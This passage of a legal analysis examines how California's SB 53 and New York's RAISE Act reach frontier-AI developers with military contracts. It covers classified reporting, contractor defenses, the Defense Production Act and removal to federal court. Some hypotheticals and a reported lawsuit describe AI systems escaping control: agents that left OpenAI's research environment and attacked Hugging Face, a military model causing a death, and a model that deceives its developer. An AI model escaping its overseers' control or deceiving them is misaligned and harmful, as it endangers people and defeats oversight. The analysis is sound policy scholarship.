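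Rubenstein seems to have the better reading of the precedents. *North Dakota* upheld a rule that drove away most of one base's suppliers, which is hard to reconcile with a test based on practical effects. In *Hencely* (2026), decided after both detention cases, the Supreme Court again described states' power over contractors broadly. But the weapons example is a real problem for his position. He relies on Congress to solve it, and Congress may act slowly or not at all. Even the four justices in *North Dakota* did not have to consider a law that left the military with no lawful supplier.

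Rubenstein's approach and that of the *Newsom* and *CoreCivic* majorities lead to similar results for the existing AI laws. Under Rubenstein's approach, nearly every duty applies to defense contractors unless a federal statute or a contractor defense displaces it. Under the majorities' approach, most of the same duties survive because they do not control anything the government does. The results would differ if a state tried to stop the military from receiving a model.

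A state also has more freedom when buying AI than when regulating the industry. Rubenstein notes that a state may require bidders for its own contracts to disclose their other government contracts or certify that they meet certain standards. Such conditions are safest if they cover all government contracts, not just federal ones. California could therefore refuse to buy from a developer that has not published a framework, even if a federal contract excused the developer from publishing one under SB 53.

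### New York's disclosure statement as a possible license

Section 1428 of the RAISE Act is the provision most like the license in *Leslie Miller*. It makes a disclosure statement a condition of operating in New York. A large developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the ownership of the model or other reported information changes.

In other ways the requirement looks more like a registration. The New York State Senate's text sets no standard of competence or safety that a developer must meet before filing, and it does not expressly let the office reject an applicant it considers unfit. Arkansas could have kept Leslie Miller off the air base by finding the company unqualified, but New York has no comparable way to keep a developer from working for the Pentagon if the developer files the form and pays.

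Even if the filing is called a registration, federal supremacy could still prevent New York from requiring it. The Third Circuit cites a 1998 decision in which another federal appeals court barred Virginia from applying its licensing and registration rules to private investigators who worked solely for the FBI. The word "solely" could matter, because a developer with commercial customers in New York has to file for its ordinary business whatever it does for the military, and the statement covers the company, not each model. Only a developer whose entire New York business was federal could make the same argument as the investigators.

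The state's choice of remedy would also matter. The daily penalty for not filing, which the office can impose only after notice and a hearing, adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of any large developer's revenue. A company could treat that as a cost of doing business, but Arkansas lost its case against Leslie Miller even though it had only fined the contractor. New York's attorney general can also seek court orders against businesses that repeatedly break the law. If the attorney general sought an order to stop a developer from running a model for the Air Force until it filed its statement, a court would probably refuse, because the state would be preventing federal work over a missing form.

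The office could also make the statement more like a license, because the Act lets it require further information and section 1428 does not specify what kind. Asking for a developer's address would be harmless, but if the office asked for proof that a military model was safe and treated an unsatisfactory answer as a failure to file, it would be reviewing the Pentagon's choice of supplier.

### The duties most open to challenge

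The table lists state duties in order, starting with those a federal contractor is least likely to defeat. The order does not account for secrecy rules or contractor defenses, and it applies where the contract does not displace the duty under section 5(d) of SB 53.

| Duty | Nearest precedent | Exposure to challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a framework and make no misleading statements | Ordinary consumer protection law | Very low |
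| Report incidents and send risk summaries to the state | Reports in *North Dakota* | Very low |
| Pay a share of the New York office's costs | Neutral taxes on contractors | Low |
| Publish a transparency report by the time of deployment | Labels in *North Dakota* | Low, unless the state tries to stop a delivery |
| File New York's disclosure statement | License in *Leslie Miller* | Low for a developer with commercial business in New York, moderate for one that works only for the federal government |
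| Follow a framework's promises about securing or monitoring a military model | Cleanup standard in *Boeing* | Moderate, and high if the contract sets a different standard |
| Follow a framework that forbids a deployment the government has ordered | *Leslie Miller* and *Newsom* | High |

The transparency report requirement is less vulnerable to a supremacy challenge than it might seem. A late report could delay a delivery to the military, but the developer controls when it finishes the report, and no state official has to approve it. In the shipping case, the carrier and the government could agree on a price but still had to wait for California to approve it.

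Promises about security and monitoring raise the *Boeing* problem. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to log everything its most capable models do and review the log every day. If the Pentagon's contract doesn't mention logs, keeping the promise adds a cost, as the minimum wage did in *Nwauzor*. If the contract requires the developer to delete all logs within an hour, a state penalty for deleting them would replace a federal instruction with a different standard.

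A framework that rules out a deployment creates the sharpest conflict. Suppose a developer's framework bars any model that can carry out major cyberattacks unaided from leaving the developer's servers, and the Air Force orders a copy of such a model for a classified network. If the developer delivers it, each state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, which would punish the company for supplying what the military ordered.

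The state's best reply is that the developer, rather than the state, wrote the rule. In *Boeing*, California's legislature had decided how clean the land should be, and in *Newsom* it had decided who could run a detention center. Here the developer made the promise and can withdraw it without anyone's permission. It could change its framework on 1 June, deliver the model on 2 June, and publish the change with a justification by 1 July. The state insists that the developer tell the public about the change, which is much closer to North Dakota's reporting requirement than to Arkansas's licensing requirement.

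That reply works only if the developer is free to publish the change and willing to make it. If the Pentagon forbids publication, the state is again penalizing the developer for following a federal decision. If the developer could publish the change but prefers to keep its rule, it might tell the Pentagon that state law prevents the delivery. A court would probably see this as the company's own refusal to sell, and the government could look for another supplier.

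## Classified information and state reporting duties

A secrecy term in a contract binds only the parties who signed it. Classification is a stronger barrier to state reporting, because giving classified facts to someone not authorized to receive them can be a federal crime regardless of the contract. Frontier developers will probably face this barrier more often. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, describes a June directive that calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and instructs agencies to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries.

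### Why a state office cannot receive classified facts

Under the executive order on classified information, a person may see it only if a federal agency has found them eligible (a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know the particular facts. An earlier order, President Clinton's 1995 *Access to Classified Information*, also requires eligibility and a need to know. Only the federal executive branch can decide that someone has a need to know, so a state can't create one by statute.

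SB 53 uses "need to know" differently from federal classification rules. It requires California's Office of Emergency Services to limit access to reports on a developer's internal use of its models to staff with "a specific need to know the information". New York's RAISE Act similarly limits access to personnel "authorized to know". A state official could meet either standard without a federal clearance, and one cleared for counterterrorism work could still have no federal need to know about an Air Force model.

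State officials can get security clearances, usually no higher than Secret, through a federal program that dates from 2010. The classification order also lists state emergency management agencies among the bodies that may receive classified information. But a federal agency has to decide to share the information with them, and a contractor can't make that decision for the agency, even if it knows that the state official has a clearance.

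Federal industrial security rules require companies with classified contracts to check a recipient's clearance and need to know before disclosing anything classified. The companies must also get the agency's approval before publishing even unclassified information about a classified contract.

The delivery method is another obstacle. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page directs developers to a web portal. Developers may send classified material only over systems that the federal government has approved for it, so they could not lawfully submit a classified report through an ordinary web portal, even to a cleared official.

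### Redacting published documents

The redaction clauses in both state laws cover the documents a developer publishes, mainly its framework and transparency reports. A developer may make redactions that are necessary to comply with federal law or that protect national security. It must describe each redaction and give the reason for it where secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

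If a framework explains how the developer protects a model's weights at a particular Air Force site, the developer could redact the passage and note that it has withheld a description of security measures at a customer's facility for national security reasons. If the agency has classified the existence of any such customer, the note can be even vaguer.

Neither law requires the developer to show the state what it redacted. An attorney general who suspects that a company is citing national security to hide an embarrassing test result would have to demand the original. The developer has to justify the redaction if the passage is merely sensitive, but if it is classified, the state's dispute is in effect with the federal agency.

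The five-year retention rule can also conflict with federal rules, which generally let a contractor keep classified material for two years after a contract ends unless the agency objects. Keeping it longer requires the agency's permission. If a developer has to return the material after two years, it can't comply with the five-year rule, and the federal rule prevails. The developer should at least ask for permission to keep the material longer.

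### Reports that go only to the state

The redaction clauses don't cover incident reports or summaries of risk from internal use. In the text reproduced by AGORA, California's clause applies when a developer "publishes documents to comply with this section". Developers send the summaries to the state without publishing them, and a different section requires the incident reports. The New York State Senate's text has the same gap.

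The two laws instead regulate what the state does with a report once it has it:

| | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public records law | Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt | Same |
| Who else in government may receive incident reports | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities, at the office's discretion |
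| National security risks of passing a report on | The state must "strongly consider" them | The office may consider them |
| The state's own annual report | Must leave out anything that would compromise national security or that federal law prohibits | Same |

These protections are reasonable for trade secrets, but they come too late for classified facts, because filing the report is already an unauthorized disclosure.

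A developer therefore has to rely on federal preemption to leave classified facts out. A developer must disclose that a redacted publication is incomplete, but neither state law requires it to tell the state that a confidential report is incomplete. The developer would be wise to do so anyway if the agency permits it, because an incomplete report that looks complete could be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

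The internal-use summaries should rarely cause a conflict. They cover the developer's own use of its models, so they mostly don't apply to a model that soldiers run on an Army network. A conflict could arise if the developer's cleared engineers used a model for classified work, or if a risk assessment relied on classified test questions from a nuclear weapons laboratory. Even then, a summary can often give the conclusion without revealing the questions.

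Most classification rests on executive orders, but a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, restricts who may receive information about the design of nuclear weapons. A developer that withholds this information from California can therefore cite an act of Congress, the firmest basis for preemption.

### An unclassified report of a classified incident

Suppose that in March 2027 a model on a classified Army network escapes its users' control and causes a technician's death. The developer might write on the states' short reporting forms that one of its frontier models escaped user control on 3 March and a person died, that the incident did not involve internal use, and that further details are classified.

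Those few words arguably satisfy both laws. The state would learn that a serious failure had happened and which company's model had failed, but not how or where. It could count the incident in its annual report and ask the federal government for more details.

The Army, however, would decide whether even this much is unclassified. Facts that are harmless separately can be classified in combination. If a local newspaper had reported a death on a particular base on 3 March, a foreign intelligence service could use the date and the developer's name to learn whose AI runs there. The Army might approve a report that gave the date only as "early March", or it might classify the fact that any incident occurred. If it did classify that fact, the developer could tell the state nothing, and federal law would displace the duty to report.

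The Army's review could easily take longer than New York's 72-hour deadline. Both laws let a developer amend a report later, so the developer should file what it already knows is unclassified and add to the report after the review. A sensible developer would agree with the agency on the wording of a minimal report when it signs the contract.

The classification order forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. A state can make little use of that rule because it doesn't know what the agency has classified. The developer can challenge a classification it thinks improper, but it may not want to quarrel with an important customer to help a state regulator.

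The order does allow an agency head to release classified facts to people without clearances when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life. If the escaped model were interfering with a hospital in Sacramento, the Army could warn the hospital and the state. The developer can't authorize that release, but it can immediately report the danger to a cleared federal authority, and that report may also satisfy the 24-hour duty.

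### Employees who know classified facts

SB 53's protection for safety employees who report dangers or violations has no exception for classified information, but it restrains only the developer. It can't authorize an employee to break federal law, and it provides no defense to a federal prosecution.

If an engineer emailed the California attorney general a classified test report showing that a military model gives dangerous help with pathogens, the engineer could face criminal charges and would very likely lose their security clearance. Courts have mostly declined to review clearance decisions since 1988, when the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal personnel board could not review the Navy's refusal to grant a clearance.

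The developer might then dismiss the engineer, who could no longer do the job. If the engineer sued and showed that the email contributed to the dismissal, SB 53 would require the developer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for an independent reason. The lost clearance might not seem independent, because the email caused it. But the industrial security rules require contractors to discipline employees who mishandle classified material, and California can't penalize a company for obeying them.

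The engineer would do much better to take the same report to a Pentagon inspector general through a channel approved for classified material. SB 53 protects that disclosure because an inspector general is a federal authority. The engineer may also tell the attorney general, in unclassified terms, that the developer has broken its own framework, though without details the state may not have much to investigate.

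SB 53 also requires large developers to let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Employees can't enter classified information in an ordinary web form, and directors without clearances can't read it. A developer with classified contracts therefore needs a second process on approved computers, run by cleared staff. These computers usually log each user's activity, which makes it hard to promise anonymity.

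### The telephone-records investigations

The closest precedent for a state inquiry into secret contractor work began in May 2006, when newspapers reported that telephone companies had given customers' call records to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency. RCR Wireless reported that the Federal Communications Commission told a congressman it could not investigate because the NSA's activities were classified. Several states tried to investigate instead.

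*In Re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (Walker, 2007) describes the inquiries in five states. New Jersey's attorney general used a consumer protection law to subpoena ten carriers for any federal orders or requests for call records. Two Missouri utility commissioners asked AT&T how many Missouri customers' records it had handed over. Connecticut's regulator took up a complaint from the American Civil Liberties Union, and Vermont's officials questioned AT&T and Verizon. Maine asked for the least. After Verizon denied giving the NSA customer records, the state's utility commission wanted the company to swear that seven of its statements were true and not misleading.

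The federal government sued to stop all five inquiries. In its *Complaint* (2006) in the Maine case, the United States said it sought to prevent the disclosure of highly confidential information. The State of New Jersey (2006) argued in a brief in its own case that the carriers could answer its subpoenas without violating federal law.

The federal government won the first ruling in February 2007, when Judge Woodcock of the federal court in Maine temporarily barred the state from enforcing its order to Verizon (*United States v. Adams*). A judicial panel then sent the cases from all five states to Vaughn Walker, the chief federal trial judge in San Francisco. In July, he denied the federal government's request to end the states' inquiries.

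Walker saw no violation of intergovernmental immunity. The states' orders applied to the carriers and imposed no duty on the government, much like the liquor reporting rule in *North Dakota*. Although the states' questions were specifically about the NSA, the laws behind the orders treated all unauthorized disclosures of customer records alike, so he found no discrimination.

The government's best argument for preemption was a 1959 statute under which no law may "be construed to require the disclosure" of the NSA's activities. Walker replied that the government could enter the state proceedings and assert that protection, or the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. He therefore saw no inevitable conflict between state and federal law. If a particular question later created one, the government could return to court.

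The government also relied on a criminal statute against revealing classified information about communications intelligence. That statute covers only information that an agency has specifically designated for restricted distribution, and the government had not claimed to have designated these records. It had not even acknowledged that the carriers had handed over any records.

In Walker's view, the executive orders on classification could displace state law only if they were necessary to carry out a federal statute, which the government did not try to show until oral argument. He left open how much the state secrets privilege would block, although the government conceded that it did not cover some of the states' questions.

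### Congress bars the inquiries

Vermont's utility board resumed its investigation in October 2007 with a narrower scope. That month, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the outcome of the litigation was uncertain and that states should not regulate the relationship between communications companies and intelligence agencies.

Congress settled the matter in July 2008 with section 803 of the FISA Amendments Act, now 50 U.S.C. § 1885b. It barred states from investigating an electronic communication service provider's alleged assistance to an intelligence agency, requiring disclosure of information about that assistance "through regulation or any other means", punishing the provider for assisting, or suing to enforce a disclosure requirement. The ban applied to pending investigations as well as new ones.

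The states argued that section 803 violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to them the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. Judge Walker of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in *In Re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2009). He reasoned that Congress may not order state officials to run a federal program, but section 803 only barred them from acting in an area that is mainly a federal responsibility.

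The states also asked the judge to separate questions about the NSA from innocuous ones, such as those about privacy policies. He refused and stopped all five inquiries completely, because each had started as an attempt to learn about the carriers' cooperation with the NSA. He wrote that a state could still ask the innocuous questions in a new inquiry with a different origin. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the states did not appeal.

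### Applying the telephone cases to AI

No statute like section 803 protects AI developers as such. Walker's 2009 ruling rested on the new statute and did not retract his 2007 reasoning, which favors the states on several points. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties on private companies and are more neutral than the telephone inquiries because their reporting forms don't ask about federal work. On this reasoning, a developer can't ignore a state reporting duty merely because its model has a military customer.

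The 2007 ruling is only a trial court's decision, however, and the Maine judge had ruled the other way. It also helps the states less where an agency has formally classified the facts. A classified defense contract normally comes with written guidance on what is secret, so a developer could show the specific designation that was missing in 2007. The developer also has a better argument about executive orders than the government made to Walker, because Congress told the president in a 1994 statute to set rules for access to classified information (U.S. Code, *Procedures*, 2014), and Clinton's 1995 order implements that statute.

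Walker's main reason for finding no conflict was that the federal government could step in and object. This reasoning works well for a subpoena, because the state has to request the information and the government has time to respond. An AI incident report is due automatically, perhaps before any federal official knows that the developer is drafting one. The developer should therefore notify the federal agency immediately so that it can object.

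Section 803 may already protect some developers that help intelligence agencies. Its definition of a communication service provider includes companies that offer computer processing to the public over a network, which arguably describes a company that runs a chatbot. Its definition of assistance covers more than handing over records. The intelligence community includes the NSA and the intelligence branches of the armed services, all part of the Defense Department. Read literally, section 803 bars California from requiring such a developer to disclose that it supplies a model to the NSA.

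A court might resist that reading, because Congress was trying to end inquiries into surveillance. Even if the court accepted it, the developer might still have to report an accident, though without naming the customer, because a routine safety reporting requirement resembles the inquiries that Walker said states could still make. The section would not help a developer that supplies a model to an ordinary combat unit.

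In the Vermont case, AT&T refused for more than four months to answer any of the state's questions. In August 2008, the department that began the inquiry reluctantly concluded that section 803 barred further investigation of the NSA matter, but it still recommended fining AT&T for ignoring the requests unrelated to security. An AI developer that withholds an entire incident report because one paragraph is classified could also risk a fine.

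### Reporting to the federal government instead

Both state laws may offer a way around the problem by letting the state accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. California's emergency office can designate only federal laws, regulations or guidance documents intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal rule does not have to provide for any report to California, so a developer could send a full classified report to the Pentagon without reporting to the state.

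Failing to meet the designated federal standard would violate SB 53, so California could in principle penalize a developer for not reporting to the Pentagon, though the state would have trouble discovering the failure if the reports were secret. The federal standard replaces only the act's incident reporting, so a developer would still have to send California its summaries of risk from internal use, which a different section requires.

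The existing defense rules are poor candidates for designation. Defense contractors generally must report cyber incidents affecting protected information to the Pentagon within 72 hours, but that rule covers compromised data and networks. A model that deceived its developer without damaging a network might never trigger the reporting duty.

*Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models* (Edwards, 2026) describes a June order meant to strengthen AI cybersecurity and support secure deployment of frontier models. Such an order could help only if it led to incident-reporting standards as demanding as the states'. An executive order also may not count as a "law, regulation, or guidance document", although rules issued under it could.

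New York's version is much less useful for classified work. A developer that relies on a federal reporting rule must send the state office copies of its federal incident reports "concurrently with sending them to federal authorities". If a report is classified, the developer can't send the copy, and the office is in the same position as if it had never accepted the federal rule. The office could use its rulemaking power to accept an unclassified version, so that it would at least know a report exists. But the statute requires "copies", so a rule accepting a one-line notice might be open to challenge.

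## Contractor defenses when the government ordered the conduct

A developer that leaves classified facts out of a report can cite federal secrecy rules. If it breaks a safety promise, it needs a different defense, most obviously that the military ordered it to. Courts accept this defense only within limits, which the Supreme Court enforced strictly in April 2026.

Suppose in 2027 a developer gives the Air Force an adapted version of its best model to defend military networks. The developer has promised in its published framework that a monitor will watch every copy of the model and halt any that tries to leave its assigned network. The Air Force's copy runs without the monitor, and the developer has published no transparency report for it. An employee complains, and New York's attorney general sues in state court for two penalties, one for departing from the framework and one for the missing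 report. The RAISE Act has no counterpart to California's clause on federal contracts, so the developer must look for a defense in federal law.

### River dikes and an escape hatch

The older contractor defense comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A company building dikes on the Missouri River for the federal government washed away part of some landowners' property. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for doing what the government validly authorized it to do. The defense fails if the contractor exceeds its instructions or if the government had no power to give them.

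The Supreme Court applied the first of these limits in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), when it refused to give a marketing company immunity. The Navy had approved recruiting texts only to people who had agreed to receive them, but the company's texts also reached people who had not. The suit sought damages set by a consumer protection statute, which suggests that contractors can at least argue *Yearsley* outside ordinary injury cases.

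*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the helicopter escape-hatch case, set a more detailed test for military equipment. A manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers it knew about that the government did not.

The Court took its reasoning from the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for negligence but excludes suits over officials' discretionary choices. Selecting a helicopter design is one of those choices. A state jury that made the manufacturer pay damages for the design would be second-guessing a decision that Congress had shielded.

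Many contractors fall outside *Boyle*. A company that sells the military a stock helicopter generally gets no protection, because nobody in the government chose the design. The Court also imagined a contract that specified an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not its construction. A state could still require a safety feature, because the manufacturer could install it and still fulfill the contract. Similarly, *Boyle* doesn't excuse a developer for leaving out a monitor if the contract specifies what the model must be able to do but doesn't mention monitors.

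### The Bagram bombing

On Veterans Day 2016, Ahmad Nayeb detonated a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield, a US base in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. He was a Taliban operative who worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. The Army required its contractors to hire Afghans wherever possible, and it had approved Nayeb despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban.

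Fluor was responsible for supervising the bomber. The Army's investigation found that Fluor had let him check out tools he didn't need for his job, which he used to build the bomb. Nobody escorted him off the base after his shift, so he could walk around undetected for nearly an hour. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted him before he reached a larger crowd. Hencely suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries, and he sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law.

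The trial court ruled for Fluor, and the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed under a doctrine called "battlefield preemption". The doctrine bars state-law injury claims arising from a contractor's part in combat activities under military command, even if the contractor disobeyed the military.

On 22 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that doctrine 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor that the government directed "to do the very thing that is the subject of the claim". The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised. State claims therefore survive where the government neither ordered nor authorized the conduct.

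The federal government had supported Fluor and proposed its own rule, which would have barred any suit arising from both combat and work within the scope of the contract. The Court rejected that rule too. It also denied that the Constitution's grant of war powers alone blocks such suits. In 1804, for example, it held a Navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship, although he was following orders, because the orders exceeded what Congress had authorized. Thomas added that Congress has expressly shielded some contractors from suits, including those that carried out nuclear weapons tests.

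The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* concludes that the Supreme Court's decision weakens key defenses long available to military contractors. The decision also overrides similar doctrines in other appeals courts, including the D.C. and Third Circuits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026).

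Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. He argued that the Constitution gives the federal government exclusive power to wage war and therefore displaces any state law that substantially interferes with that power. At trial, Fluor would try to blame the military. Lawyers might demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders about their decision to trust a former Taliban member. Contractors in future wars might weigh a commander's needs against what a jury could think years later.

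Alito's concern applies to AI too, because a developer sued over a model used in combat would probably blame the unit that used it, and a state court would have to examine what the unit did. But his test requires substantial interference, and he gave a 2012 case as an example of what falls short. The justices in that case unanimously rejected the argument that a state law was invalid because it might lead to phone calls and emails that federal immigration officers did not want. A duty to publish basic facts about a model seems closer to that burden than to a trial about base security.

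### A penalty in place of damages

Neither *Yearsley* nor *Boyle* involved a state enforcing a duty to publish. *Boyle* fits such a case poorly because a court can decide whether a developer published a report without judging anyone's design choices. Its three conditions are also hard to apply to a failure to publish. Even a contract that describes a model in detail contains no specification about publishing unless it forbids publication or requires the agency to approve it.

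A penalty for obeying a government order conflicts with the order more directly than damages do, because a penalty is meant to change the contractor's behavior, while damages compensate someone the contractor hurt. A developer could also incur a penalty without harming anyone, just by doing what its contract required.

A developer in this position would probably do better to argue that its contract plainly conflicts with state law than to try to satisfy *Boyle*'s conditions. The Court in *Hencely* repeated that state law yields where the duty it imposes is "precisely contrary" to the one in the contract, and that principle applies even if no one was injured. If the Air Force contract forbids the developer to publish anything about the model, the New York penalty for the missing report should fail. If the contract doesn't mention publication, the developer could have obeyed both the contract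 and the law, so it owes the penalty.

### Ordered, tolerated or never disclosed

The missing monitor is a closer question, and the answer depends on what the Air Force knew and said.

Suppose the contract required delivery without the monitor because the monitor sent data outside the classified network. The developer has a strong case under *Boyle* and *Yearsley* because it can show the written specification, prove that the model conformed to it, and produce its memo warning the Air Force of the danger.

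New York would reply that it is suing because the developer left a promise in a public document after the promise had stopped being true, not because the monitor was removed. The Air Force never asked the developer to leave the promise there. The outcome therefore depends on how the court describes "the very thing" at issue. New York's description seems right unless the Air Force also forbade the developer to revise its framework, in which case the defense should succeed.

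The developer must also show that the instruction came from someone with the authority to give it. In ordinary federal procurement, only an authorized contracting officer can change a contract. An email from a colonel without that authority may be a request that the developer could have refused.

Now suppose the Air Force gave no instruction. The developer mentioned at a planning meeting that it would leave out the monitor because it slowed the model down, and nobody objected. The Bagram case suggests the developer would have a weak defense. The Army knew about Nayeb's past and approved his hiring, but that didn't make Fluor's failure to supervise him the Army's decision. Lower courts applying *Boyle* have also refused to count it as government approval when officials signed off on a contractor's drawings without real review.

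The phrase "neither ordered nor authorized" still gives the developer a possible argument, because authorizing something takes less than ordering it. If an Air Force official reviewed a plan that listed the monitor as absent, considered the risk and signed the plan, the developer could argue that the official had authorized the omission. The test in *Hencely* is whether the conduct can "reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision". The Court took that wording from a 2021 Second Circuit ruling, which federal trial courts in New York must follow. An official's silence in a meeting probably does not meet that standard.

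If the developer dropped the monitor to meet a deadline and told nobody, it has no contractor defense, even though the model runs on a classified military network, because the military didn't make that decision. The developer's position resembles Fluor's, and it may also have broken its contract.

The same reasoning applies to the transparency report. An officer who knows the developer has not published one has not forbidden the developer to publish. A developer that expects to rely on an instruction should get it in writing from an authorized official and keep a copy of its warning about the risks.

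### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Congress has given companies stronger protection when they follow orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. Under section 707, now 50 U.S.C. § 4557, nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" for an act or failure to act that results "directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule, regulation or order under the act.

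Section 707 avoids several weaknesses of the judge-made defenses. It expressly covers penalties, so a developer need not argue that a doctrine about injuries extends to them. It covers failures to act, which could include a failure to publish. It protects a company even if a court later finds the order invalid, whereas *Yearsley* requires valid authority. It is also an act of Congress, so it provides the legal text that Fluor lacked.

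The immunity covers only what results from compliance. If an order under the act required delivery without the monitor, New York could not penalize the developer for delivering the model that way. The state could still argue that the developer's own neglect caused its failure to correct its framework. Section 707 also doesn't mention injunctions, so the state might ask a court to order the correction without seeking a penalty.

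The Pentagon routinely gives its contracts a priority rating under the Defense Production Act. A rating alone would not help the developer much, because it sets which orders a supplier must fill first and does not affect whether a model needs a monitor or a public report.

Courts have not settled how far section 707 reaches. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, sought government reimbursement for their settlement with veterans. The Supreme Court held that section 707 provides immunity, not reimbursement. It did not decide whether, as the government argued, the section protects companies only from customers whose orders were displaced by the government's. Under the government's reading, "penalties" might mean only late fees in private contracts, in which case the section would not protect a company against a state attorney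 general. The words "any act or failure to act" favor a wider reading.

It is also uncertain whether informal pressure counts as an order. In 1976 the Fifth Circuit let the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas rely on the act to excuse late deliveries of airliners, although officials had mostly made informal demands that it put military production first. A developer that removed a safeguard after an official threatened to invoke the act could cite that case. But it concerned scheduling, and a court might be less willing to accept a threat as the legal basis for changing a product.

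The act's sunset clause expressly exempts section 707, but the power to issue priority orders expires unless Congress renews it. A 2018 law extended that power to 30 September 2025, so a developer that receives a later order needs to check that a further extension covered the date of the order. If none did, the developer could still invoke the protection for complying with invalid orders, but the state would argue that an order issued under an expired power was never issued under the act.

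In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the act to require reports from companies training AI models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold the state laws now use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A developer could have complied with both a reporting requirement like that one and a state's, so section 707 would not have excused it from the state's.

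Requiring a developer to supply a model without its safeguards would go much further. The Pentagon seems to have come closest in February 2026, when Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic. The regulations on priority orders let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. A developer could argue that a version without safeguards is a product it has never sold, while the government would call it the same product with different settings.

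### Moving the case to federal court

A developer may prefer that a federal judge decide whether these defenses apply. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1442, a federal officer or a person "acting under" one can move a case from state to federal court if it relates to an act done under the officer's authority. The defendant must also have a colorable federal defense, meaning a plausible one that may still lose. The federal court would still apply state law, so New York's statute would govern New York's claims.

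The Supreme Court made it easier for contractors to move lawsuits from state to federal court five days before it decided *Hencely*. In *Chevron USA Inc. v. Plaquemines Parish* (2026), local governments had sued oil companies under a state coastal law, arguing among other things that the companies lacked permits. Chevron wanted to move a suit over its oil production during the Second World War to federal court because it had refined aviation fuel for the military at the time. The Fifth Circuit had found that the production was not sufficiently related to the refining contracts, but the justices unanimously disagreed.

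Thomas wrote the opinion in this case too. He held that a defendant need not show that its federal duties "specifically required or strictly caused" the conduct (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Widens Federal Officer Removal Path In Louisiana Coastal Case*, 2026). A close relationship between the conduct and the federal work is enough (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Chevron USA Inc. v. Plaquemines Parish, Louisiana*, 2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but would have required a causal link (Howe, *Court unanimously sides with oil and gas companies*, 2026).

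A developer that adapted a model for the Air Force under contract would have a good argument for removal to federal court, because the missing monitor is closely related to that work. A developer that sold an unchanged commercial model would less clearly be "acting under" a federal officer. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that a cigarette maker did not act under a federal agency merely by following its rules on testing cigarettes. The Court contrasted the company with contractors that help the government produce things it needs.

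Under *Chevron*, a developer can therefore reach federal court without showing that the military ordered its conduct, but under *Hencely* it usually can't win there on a contractor defense without showing that the military at least authorized the conduct. If the Air Force knew about the missing monitor and did not object, the developer might well obtain removal and then lose. If the Air Force never knew, the developer might not have even a plausible contractor defense, and a federal judge would probably send the case back to state court unless the developer had another federal defense.

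The developer normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to remove the case to federal court. Section 1442 also covers state-court proceedings to enforce a subpoena, so a developer could go to federal court while the attorney general is still investigating. It probably does not cover a penalty hearing held by New York's new AI office, because the office is an agency, not a court.

### California's suit against OpenAI

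The first large state case over frontier AI testing does not seem to depend on SB 53. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents left OpenAI's research environment in July and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. By its own account, OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it.

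The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes the same two claims. Neither the caption nor the complaint's introduction mentions SB 53. That act could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, which the state can prove by showing violations of other statutes. The complaint alleges that OpenAI violated its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. If those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, the same facts could support penalties under SB 53.

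Bonta had good reasons to rely on laws broader than SB 53. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the complaint's introduction describes neither. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but most such events may fall outside SB 53's reporting duty. The broader laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

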